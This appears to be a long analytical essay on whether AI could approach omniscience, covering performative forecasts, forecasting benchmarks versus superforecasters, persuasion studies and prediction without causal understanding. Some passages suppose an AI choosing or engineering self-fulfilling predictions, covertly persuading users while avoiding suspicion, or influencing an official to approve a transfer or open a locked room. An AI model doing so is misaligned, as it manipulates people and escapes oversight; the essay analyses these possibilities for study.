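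*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an AI how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the AI answered 10%, 80% or 90%, the investors' reaction would make that answer correct, although only precariously for 80%. The AI therefore can't choose between these answers on accuracy alone, and its choice partly decides what happens to the company.

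The usual ways of scoring forecasts can make this worse. Under the logarithmic score, a correct forecast of 80% loses about 0.72 bits on average, while correct forecasts of 10% and 90% each lose about 0.47. An AI trained only to score well would avoid 80% and have no reason to prefer success to failure. An answer that made failure certain would score even better. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) and *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) warn that scoring can reward a predictor for making the world more predictable. Heitzig proposes removing the choice by having the AI report a set of probabilities that a fixed rule selects in advance.

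A system that can act has even more freedom, because it can help make its predictions come true. Ismael points out that if someone asks a predictor what answer it is about to display, any answer it gives will be right, so it can choose the one whose effects it prefers. She argues that decisions work similarly. Someone who decides to go for a walk can usually predict that they will, and the decision helps make the prediction true. A system with enough money could predict that a company will fail and then buy up the supplies the company needs. Such a forecast might be very reliable, but its accuracy would be evidence of the system's power as well as its foresight. A system could even predict the box with two lights if it could swap the wires to the lamps.

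## How well AI systems forecast events and influence people

People already forecast elections, wars and interest rates with some success. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the best human forecasters may be nearly as good as any forecaster can get, because much of the error would remain even for the best possible forecaster with the available data. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

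If they are right, even a superintelligence would know little more than a good team of analysts about what governments and voters will do. It would also be little better than a skilled fraudster at talking people into things that harm them.

The AI researcher François Chollet made a more general argument in March 2026, in posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion. Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes less and less difference once the ball is nearly a sphere. He accepts that individual people fall short of the bound and that machines have more speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those benefits from external tools.

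Any set of data limits what anyone can infer from it, so the dispute is about how close people are to that limit. Smith thinks people may be close in some areas, such as deciding where to have lunch. But he points out that a group of experts has to put its findings into words to share them, whereas an AI could use patterns too complicated for anyone to explain, which he calls "cloud laws". Language may be an example, because AI models learned to use it fluently after researchers had spent decades failing to reduce it to simple rules. If politics or economies also follow such patterns, AI could forecast them much better than people do.

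### Scoring a forecast

Most tests of forecasting use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For example, the day before the US elections of November 2026, prices on the betting site Polymarket implied a 43% chance that the Democrat Josh Turek would win Iowa's Senate seat. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave him 52%. Turek won, so Polymarket scored (1 − 0.43)² ≈ 0.32 and the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.52)² ≈ 0.23. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

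Suppose that the best possible forecaster with the available data would give an event a probability of p. Someone who announces f instead can expect a score of

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

A better forecaster could remove the first term but not the second, which is the irreducible error. If p is 80%, the best possible expected score is 0.16, and a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.17. Being wrong by ten percentage points therefore adds only 0.01 to the expected score, so a small difference in Brier scores can reflect a large difference in knowledge.

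An average score also doesn't show how much of the error is irreducible. An ideal forecaster would score about 0.08 if the evidence justified 91% confidence on every question. An underconfident forecaster would score about the same by giving a 72% probability to events that the evidence made certain.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Every two weeks, the systems receive 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. A program generates half of them from regularly updated records. One example is whether there will be more riots than usual in the Philippines over a certain 30 days. The other half come from forecasting and betting sites and include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Because the events haven't happened yet, no model can have learned the answers in training.

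The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty. For questions from betting and forecasting sites, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. For the remaining questions, it estimates difficulty from how well other forecasters did.

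*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. Compared with always answering 50%, GPT-4.5 had made 60% of the possible improvement and the superforecasters 68%. These percentages assume that a perfect score of zero is achievable. If the lowest achievable score were 0.07, the superforecasters would have made 94% of the possible improvement.

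AI models had overtaken the general public at forecasting during the previous year, and their forecasting scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Bastani and colleagues calculated that, at this rate, the models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model assess their reasoning. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time, compared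 with about 15% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first named AI system to do so. FRI considers these questions a better test of judgement because they often concern unusual events. On the other questions, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters in early results. FRI still says the overall evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

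### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison were two years old. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally perform better, and differently, in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point about teams matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams. FRI agrees that comparisons with the 2024 forecasts become less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

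Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports further doubts from an FRI survey. One respondent pointed out that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance. Luck could easily explain a single system's narrow lead, but it explains similar results from several developers less well. Other respondents said that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where AI benefits from access to data rather than better judgement. But using more data than people can is still a way of knowing more, so it counts towards near-omniscience. The objection is more relevant to political questions on which there is little data.

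Another problem is that AI systems see the market price when they answer a market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated how much the price helps. FRI's own test models typically did little better than always answering 50% when they couldn't see the price. Seeing it brought them to the equivalent of a Brier score of about 0.10, but simply copying it would have given them a better score of about 0.085.

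Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price the forecasters saw, but FRI's scoring uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and more accurate. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 beat the older price, though some were probably lucky. So the analysis shows that no system reliably beat the newer price, which a system with internet access could have looked up, but it doesn't show that AI systems add nothing to the older price in their instructions.

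Cassi's system (0.022 better than the market) and the superforecasters (0.017 better) came closest. Each would pass an ordinary significance test if it were the only entry. Dominus thinks it is fair to test each alone because others had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the standard of comparison. But FRI singled out Cassi's system because it was leading on largely the same data, so it may have been chosen partly because it was lucky.

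Other evidence also suggests that the best human forecasters can beat the market. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and only matched the market in forecasting US interest-rate decisions. It says that superforecasters have consistently done better on these decisions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket in 16 races. Alaska was still undecided, but the superforecasters would be ahead whoever won there.

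That is a small sample, and the races were not independent. Superforecasters gave the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan a higher chance of winning than Polymarket did, and all three won. These races account for about 0.011 of the 0.015 difference. If one national trend helped all three candidates, the result is closer to one good forecast than three. Still, it suggests that market prices have some error that a better forecaster could remove.

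### Contests on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by giving people and AI bots the same new questions. It also hides the people's forecasts from the bots, though the bots may still look up market prices elsewhere. In each contest, Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of a team of leading bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

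| Contest | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---:|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In July 2026, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's finding that its professional forecasters were far ahead of bots. Metaculus has since published the results of its two 2026 contests, and both were nearly level. In spring, according to Metaculus, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots won by larger margins on many of the others. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference was far too small to distinguish from chance.

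Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Combining the bots' forecasts helps only if the bots are well chosen. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the best ten.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where anyone can compete. A bot came third in spring 2026. In July, Metaculus users gave bots a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had thought that AI could not compete with the best people on political questions. He has since worked with an AI forecasting company, but his change of mind fits the Metaculus results.

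### What a ceiling would look like

Parity is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's hypothesis that AI will catch up with the best people and then stop. But AI would also reach parity on its way to becoming much better. Alexander therefore treats forecasting as a test of whether the human level is special. In July 2026 he expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

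A small lead would be hard to detect. With 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval in Metaculus's spring contest extended about 3.6 points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to one point either side would take roughly 1,300 questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also say it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human faults, such as poor calibration. They would need to say how large a lead counts as "meaningful" before a small one could refute their claim.

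A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million questions and betting contracts, which found that crowds were generally well calibrated but biased in some highly consequential areas. Correcting those biases would improve the forecasts, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can be far from the irreducible error. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but has a mean squared error of 0.21, and a meteorologist can achieve a much lower one.

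Human accuracy at prediction can also stop improving well below the achievable limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. A long human plateau is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling. Elections may be different, because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, while the data available a month before an election may not determine who wins.

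Forecasts of AI progress show that people and AI can make the same systematic error. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, to take one of his examples, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, that year. A single surprise proves little, since 5% events do happen, but a better forecaster could correct repeated errors in the same direction.

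Parity also applies only to ordinary questions about what will happen. A planner needs to know what would happen if it took a given action. About a year before Alexander's article, FRI tested AI on conditional questions and found that it did significantly worse. Even a correct conditional forecast may not identify the effect of an action. For example, a bad economy might help the opposition win an election and then continue afterwards, so an opposition victory could predict a bad economy without causing it. FRI is now testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

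The best evidence of a ceiling on forecasting accuracy would be AI systems that kept improving at other tasks while forecasting only as well as strong human teams on the same new questions. If there is a ceiling, systems built in very different ways should also make the same mistakes, because better reasoning would no longer help. New data should still help, since they lower the irreducible error. If AI systems' lead over these teams kept growing across thousands of questions, that would be evidence against a ceiling at the human level.

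### Predicting individual lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) found something close to this pattern in data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from each child's birth to age nine. They tried to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and eviction, and the main carer's job loss and participation in job training.

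The researchers received the age-15 outcomes for half the families to train their models. The organisers kept other families' outcomes secret and scored the predictions against them using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the training-data average for every family.

Among predictions from 160 teams, the best had an R² of about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller, and an R² of 0.05 means it is less than 3% smaller. The best models were only slightly better than a simple model that used four variables, three about the mother and one about the same or a similar outcome at age nine.

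The teams used many different methods, but for each outcome even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. This suggests that the data limited accuracy more than the choice of method did. The outcomes could still be predictable in principle. The survey had several times as many variables as there were families to learn from, so a useful pattern might have been too weak to detect. A superintelligence might recognise some of these patterns from its knowledge of other families. It could also have bank records or private messages that the survey never collected.

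In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They distinguished irreducible error, which comes from information missing from the data, from learning error, which comes from having too few examples to find the right pattern. They concluded that people should expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

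The best-known later advance used much more data on a different task. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a model called life2vec on detailed Danish records covering millions of people. It predicted early death better than the other models they tried. This shows that large records of people's lives contain patterns that simpler methods miss. It doesn't show that a newer model would do much better on the Fragile Families outcomes, because death has well-documented risk factors such as age and illness.

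### Persuasion

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Such a large advantage over skilled professionals suggests that human persuaders are not near the limit of how persuasive a system can be.

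But Narayanan and Kapoor made a narrower prediction, about persuading people to act against their own interests. They had already criticised an earlier AI safety test that asked participants to donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. The same applies to the donations in the 2026 study, which donors may have been glad to make. Revealing a password to a fraudster is against a person's interests, and AI's advantage could be smaller there.

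*AI is Not Normal Technology* says the evidence is already refuting their prediction. It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponents, won most one-on-one debates with people. It also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These deaths are grave evidence that AI may contribute to serious harm, but they don't show whether it manipulates people better than a skilled human can. The debates did compare AI with people, but the participants had little to lose by being persuaded.

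Influencing people secretly seems to be much harder than persuading them openly. In an experiment with 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, November 2026) had a chatbot covertly argue against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

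The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open conversation could concentrate on it. This may explain most of the difference, rather than secrecy itself. But an AI trying to avoid detection would also have to wait, because people will become suspicious of a chatbot that keeps returning to one policy. A more capable system might find subtler ways to raise the subject, or influence what people read elsewhere.

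Even a shift of one point could decide a close election if it lasted and affected enough voters. Open persuasion is much stronger, but opponents can see it and respond, perhaps with an equally persuasive AI. Neither effect would necessarily help a system that needs one particular official to approve a transfer or open a locked room. The system can't tell from an average shift of 21 points who will change their mind, and chaotic activity in the brain may make individual responses harder to predict.

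A direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would have AI and experienced salespeople try to sell participants a bet that the participants could work out was bad for them. Participants would stake their own money, and the researchers would refund it afterwards. If AI sold far more of these bets, that would be good reason to doubt that human persuaders are near the limit of persuasion when the target has something to lose.

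## Correct predictions without knowledge of the mechanism

Predicting an outcome correctly and knowing its mechanism are different abilities, and a forecaster can have either one without the other. Astronomers have both for eclipses, which they can date centuries ahead using the law of gravity. The laws governing a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, are just as well known, but its motion is chaotic, so nobody can predict where it will be after a minute of fast swinging.

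A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AI programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can often predict that shape accurately, but *How Do Proteins Fold?* (2025) explains that these predictions don't settle how the chain folds into it. Some biologists think the chain can take many different paths, and others think it passes through fixed intermediate stages.

| | Mechanism known | Mechanism largely unknown |
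|---|---|---|
| Outcome predictable | The date of an eclipse | The folded shape of a protein |
| Outcome not predictable | A double pendulum's position after a minute of fast swinging | A child's perseverance at age 15, from family records |

### Observing and intervening

The mechanism matters most to someone who wants to change the outcome. Suppose the air pressure is low on 20 days out of 100, and a storm follows on 15 of them. Storms also follow 4 of the other 80 days. If a barometer is accurate, a low reading means a 75% chance of a storm. But moving the needle by hand doesn't change the air pressure, so the chance of a storm is 19%, the average over all days, whichever way someone moves it.

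In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(Y | X) is the probability of Y when one observes X, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when someone makes X happen. If Y is a storm and X is a low reading, the first probability is 75% and the second is 19%.

The two can even point in opposite directions. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 400 of the severe cases and 100 of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 40% die with the drug and 60% without it. Among mild cases, 5% die with it and 10% without it. Altogether, 165 of the 500 treated patients die and 100 of the 500 untreated ones, so

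P(death | drug) = 33% and P(death | no drug) = 20%.

An insurer could use these figures to forecast deaths accurately. But treated patients die more often only because doctors give the drug mostly to the sickest. If severity is the only thing that affects both who gets the drug and who dies, the effect of the drug comes from averaging over all patients:

P(death | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%,

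P(death | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

A hospital that stopped using the drug because of the insurer's figures could expect 350 deaths among its next 1,000 patients instead of 265, even though the insurer's forecasts were correct.

### Do protein predictors know how proteins fold?

Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, compared eight structure-prediction programs with experiments on 170 proteins. They modified seven of the programs to record the shapes each one tried before reaching its answer, and DeepMind supplied similar records for AlphaFold 2. Experiments show that 90 of the proteins fold in a single step and 80 pass through an intermediate stage. The best of the seven programs, RoseTTAFold, distinguished the two groups with a score of 0.675, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The length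 of the protein chain alone was a better predictor, with a score of 0.739. For 11 proteins with known intermediates, the programs were between 45% and 54% accurate about which parts had already come together, which is about as good as guessing. AlphaFold 2, with only one record per protein, seemed to do about as well as RoseTTAFold on the first task and no better on the intermediates.

This mainly tests whether the programs follow the protein's route. A program could have learned which shapes are stable and still search for the best one in an order that no real protein follows. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) found evidence that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function, which measures how stable a shape is and can rank candidate shapes by quality. They think AlphaFold uses data on related proteins to guide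 where it searches.

Changing the protein is a more direct test of whether a program has learned the mechanism. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) did this with four programs that predict how a protein holds a smaller molecule. In one protein, the researchers put glycine, the smallest amino acid, in place of every amino acid that touches the molecule, which removes most of what holds the molecule there. All four programs still put the molecule in the same pocket. The researchers then made similar changes to 285 protein–molecule pairs. AlphaFold 3 left the molecule where it was in more than half of the pairs it had originally predicted correctly, even when bulky amino acids should have filled the pocket.

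Masters and colleagues relied on chemical reasoning for what should happen, but experiments show that some proteins do change shape. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) tested disruptive changes to 200 proteins. Even with 40% of the amino acids changed, AlphaFold 3 on average predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. Its predictions also changed little for 15 proteins that switch folds in experiments, although the mutations targeted the parts that cause the switch. Predictions from another program, ESMFold, changed much more, but it is still unclear whether the new shapes are right.

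AlphaFold's reliance on related proteins may explain this behaviour. In *AlphaInterp* (Feldman and Skolnick, 2026), removing the data on related proteins reduced AlphaFold 3's average score for matching the true shape from 0.94 to 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper likens the program to an advanced system for recognising known folds. But Roney and Ovchinnikov would also expect a large drop, because a program could be able to recognise a stable shape and still need those data to find it.

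Some evidence suggests that AlphaFold has learned more about proteins than its usual predictions show. Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, weakened and slightly blurred the numbers that AlphaFold 2 had learned in training. As the damage increased, the predicted structure of the protein ubiquitin unfolded in the order known from experiments, whereas random damage of the same size produced incoherent structures. The method failed to find the second shape of KaiB, a protein that switches between two shapes. One success is weak evidence, but the match for ubiquitin would be a strange coincidence if AlphaFold had learned nothing about which parts of that protein are most stable.

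A program can learn more about the folding route if its training data include shapes from along that route. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence*, trained a system called FoldScape on about a million simulated shapes from 10,000 proteins. It can generate shapes at any chosen stage between unfolded and folded, and it covered 72% of the range on one measure of folding, compared with 5% for AlphaFold 3, which was not designed for this. But some of the training simulations assume the final shape from the start, and others pull the protein apart by its ends. FoldScape may therefore have learned how proteins fold in these simulations rather than how they fold in nature.

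### Orbits without gravity

Planets are a simpler test, because the mechanism is known exactly. Johannes Kepler could predict their positions from ellipses before Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

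The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system. Its predictions were poor, though a model that already used gravity to predict orbits should have done this easily. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

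This test was partly unfair, because a planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its orbit. The model therefore had almost no way to learn the mass, which the force depends on. But the model also did badly on our solar system, where the researchers had scaled the forces so that the planets' masses didn't matter. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, from whose motion the masses can be inferred, and the formula was still wrong.

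They found something similar in the board game Othello. When they asked a model trained to predict moves to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. It seemed to have learned about as much of the board as it needed to predict moves.

In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found how to get a model to learn the force. They noticed that Vafa's model treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels and had only roughly learned which labels were close together. They used ordinary numbers instead and added noise in training so that the model would learn to correct its own errors. When the model was given 100 earlier positions, it learned ellipses. They could read the shape of the orbit from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the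 last two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well.

The reason is simple. If r(t) is the planet's position and a(t) its acceleration, then for a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

A model that sees two positions lacks only the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. To predict well, it must work out something equivalent to the force. The researchers could restrict the model this way because they already knew that two positions were enough, which nobody would know in advance about an undiscovered law.

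The model that had learned ellipses also predicted positions better, because many past positions help average out noise. Training a system to forecast as accurately as possible can therefore lead it away from the mechanism. If the sun suddenly lost 60% of its mass, Newton's law implies that the Earth would fly off into space, but a model that had only learned to continue ellipses would predict that the Earth stays in orbit.

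### Weather that runs backwards

AI weather models forecast well even though tiny errors in them don't grow as fast as they should. Researchers test this by starting many forecasts from almost identical states and measuring how quickly the winds diverge. In physics-based models, the smallest disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that in typical AI models, disturbances grow at the same rate whatever their size.

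They also trained AI models to predict yesterday's weather from today's, then the day before's, and so on. These predictions were useful up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for forecasts. A physics-based model run backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences, and reversing them magnifies every error rapidly. A faithful simulation of the air would therefore not run backwards as easily as the AI models do. The AI models break no law of physics by inferring the past, since people can also guess yesterday's weather from today's map.

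To find the cause, the researchers used a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A model trained only on the slow variables, at long time steps, forecast them well but missed the rapid growth of errors. A model trained on all the variables, at the shortest time step, reproduced that growth and failed when run backwards, as it should. As with the orbits, the model closer to the mechanism was the poorer forecaster, about seven times worse on the slow variables.

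Chen and colleagues studied how energy moves between small and large wind patterns. Three AI models had realistic amounts of energy at each scale, but the energy did not move from small patterns to large ones as expected. It did in NeuralGCM, which combines AI with equations for the large-scale flow, though that model had too little energy in medium-sized patterns. Both studies measure AI models against physics-based models, which have faults too. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that other tests show AI weather models have learned some real dynamics.

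### When knowing the outcome is enough

People often need only the forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know how likely rain is and that umbrellas keep rain off. Because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather, a forecaster who has looked at the sky need not distinguish P(rain | umbrella) from P(rain | do(umbrella)). The same is true for a ship's captain avoiding a storm, or a biologist who wants the shape of a natural protein similar to those AlphaFold learned from.

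These predictions can fail when conditions change. A forecaster who has learned that X usually comes with Y will be wrong if whatever connected them no longer does. Interventions often break the connection, as when someone moves the barometer's needle or replaces the amino acids that hold a molecule, but unintended changes can break it too. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite work in which simple data-driven models that lacked some of a system's variables failed to reproduce its response to an outside influence. They warn that AI climate models could have a similar weakness.

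Rare events are difficult to predict because the training data contain few examples of them. They also hardly affect average scores. A forecaster who misses an event that happens once in 1,000 cases can still be right 99.9% of the time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a study in which physics-based models beat AI models at forecasting record-breaking extremes. But AI weather models can learn about an event that is unprecedented in one region from similar events in other regions, if those events work in the same way.

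### Regularities that nobody can state

On Noahpinion, Noah Smith describes "cloud laws", which are "causal regularities" too complicated for anyone to explain. He suggests that AI might find them in economics, plasmas or turbulent air and put them to use, which might seem to make knowledge of mechanisms less important.

People already use knowledge of this kind. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors for chip-making machines are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. He says nobody at Zeiss can fully explain how the company makes them, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. An AI with cameras and sensors throughout a factory could learn these tricks and suggest many more to try.

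AI weather models give his idea some support. Before they existed, one estimate was that forecasting the weather purely from past data would take 10³⁰ years of records. The models do it with about 40 years' worth, apparently by learning the average effect of small motions. Nobody has written that effect down in a form a meteorologist could apply by hand.

But Smith assumes that the regularities are causal, and a pattern in past data may not be. An AI could find a pattern involving thousands of variables in hospital records that predicts deaths extremely well, and still make the mistake about the drug. Even a causal regularity may hold only in the conditions where the AI found it. The tricks that work in one Zeiss factory might fail with a different furnace. Newton's law shows which quantities matter, so an engineer can work out what happens on the Moon. If nobody can state a regularity, it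 is much harder to predict where it will fail. Liu and colleagues similarly speculate that only a model that has learned the mechanism can reliably handle situations far outside its training data.

Diffuse knowledge is still useful despite this objection. Zeiss's employees found their tricks by changing things and seeing what happened, so they know the tricks work at Zeiss. An AI that did the same and kept checking the results could control a process very well without understanding it in any way people would recognise.

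### What experiments add

A system can forecast well without being nearly omniscient. It could forecast elections, prices and illnesses about as well as the data allow and still be unable to predict the effects of a new tax, message or drug. Two systems could make identical forecasts but differ completely in their ability to predict such effects, so a forecasting contest would not show which was better at planning.

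Experiments can distinguish causation from correlation. If the hospital tossed a coin to decide who got the drug, severity would no longer affect the choice, and P(death | drug) would equal P(death | do(drug)). With the death rates above, a trial of about 400 patients would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that the drug saves lives. The AI agents in ARIA's virtual worlds also learned hidden rules by experimenting. A system that could run thousands of trials a day might learn the effects of its actions quickly, even if it started with only correlations.

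Some actions are hard to test. A government can introduce a currency only once under the same circumstances, and people who notice that someone is experimenting on them may change their behaviour. Small trials can also mislead. A message that persuades one voter may fail when millions of people see and discuss it. A system could run the experiment in a simulation instead, but the simulation would be reliable only if its builder had modelled the relevant mechanisms correctly.

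A superintelligence would not have to discover every mechanism itself. The orbit model was trained only on positions, while a general system could read Newton and the results of centuries of experiments. The failures of these narrow models show that a superintelligence's forecasting record would be weak evidence of what it knew about mechanisms, but not that it would be ignorant of them. To predict the outcome of an action that nobody had tried and that it could try only once, it would have to rely on mechanisms it had learned elsewhere, and those mechanisms would have to hold in the new situation.

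## Predicting the result of a stronger player's moves without predicting the moves

Someone who doesn't know how Garry Kasparov chooses his chess moves can still predict that he will win. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not a contender for the world championship. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart. He can only guess either player's next move by looking for the best move he can find, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is stronger lets him predict who will win, but it doesn't change his guess about any move.

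He answers that someone who believes Kasparov is stronger can predict what kind of position the game will end in. A chess game can end in a vast number of positions, each of which is a win for Kasparov, a win for Mr. G or a draw, and the believer gives more probability to the positions in which Kasparov has won. This prediction is vague about where the pieces will be but easy to test, because a huge number of final positions would count against it.

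Measured in bits, a spectator can be far more uncertain about Kasparov's moves than about the result of his game. If they find four moves equally plausible at each of his 40 turns, they lack 80 bits of information about his moves. If they also give him a 90% chance of winning and divide the rest equally between a draw and a loss, they lack only about 0.57 bits about the result.

Most methods that predict the end of a process also predict its middle. If a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes, and the same rule predicts tails after 37. Yudkowsky, however, can predict that a friend will get him to the airport without predicting any particular turn on the route. He doesn't even need to know where in the city they start, but he does need to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city.

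### Vingean uncertainty

Writers on AI use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure of a smarter agent's next action but confident of the result it will reach. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that every writer who imagines a greater intelligence meets the same problem, and that once such intelligences exist, the world will "pass beyond our understanding".

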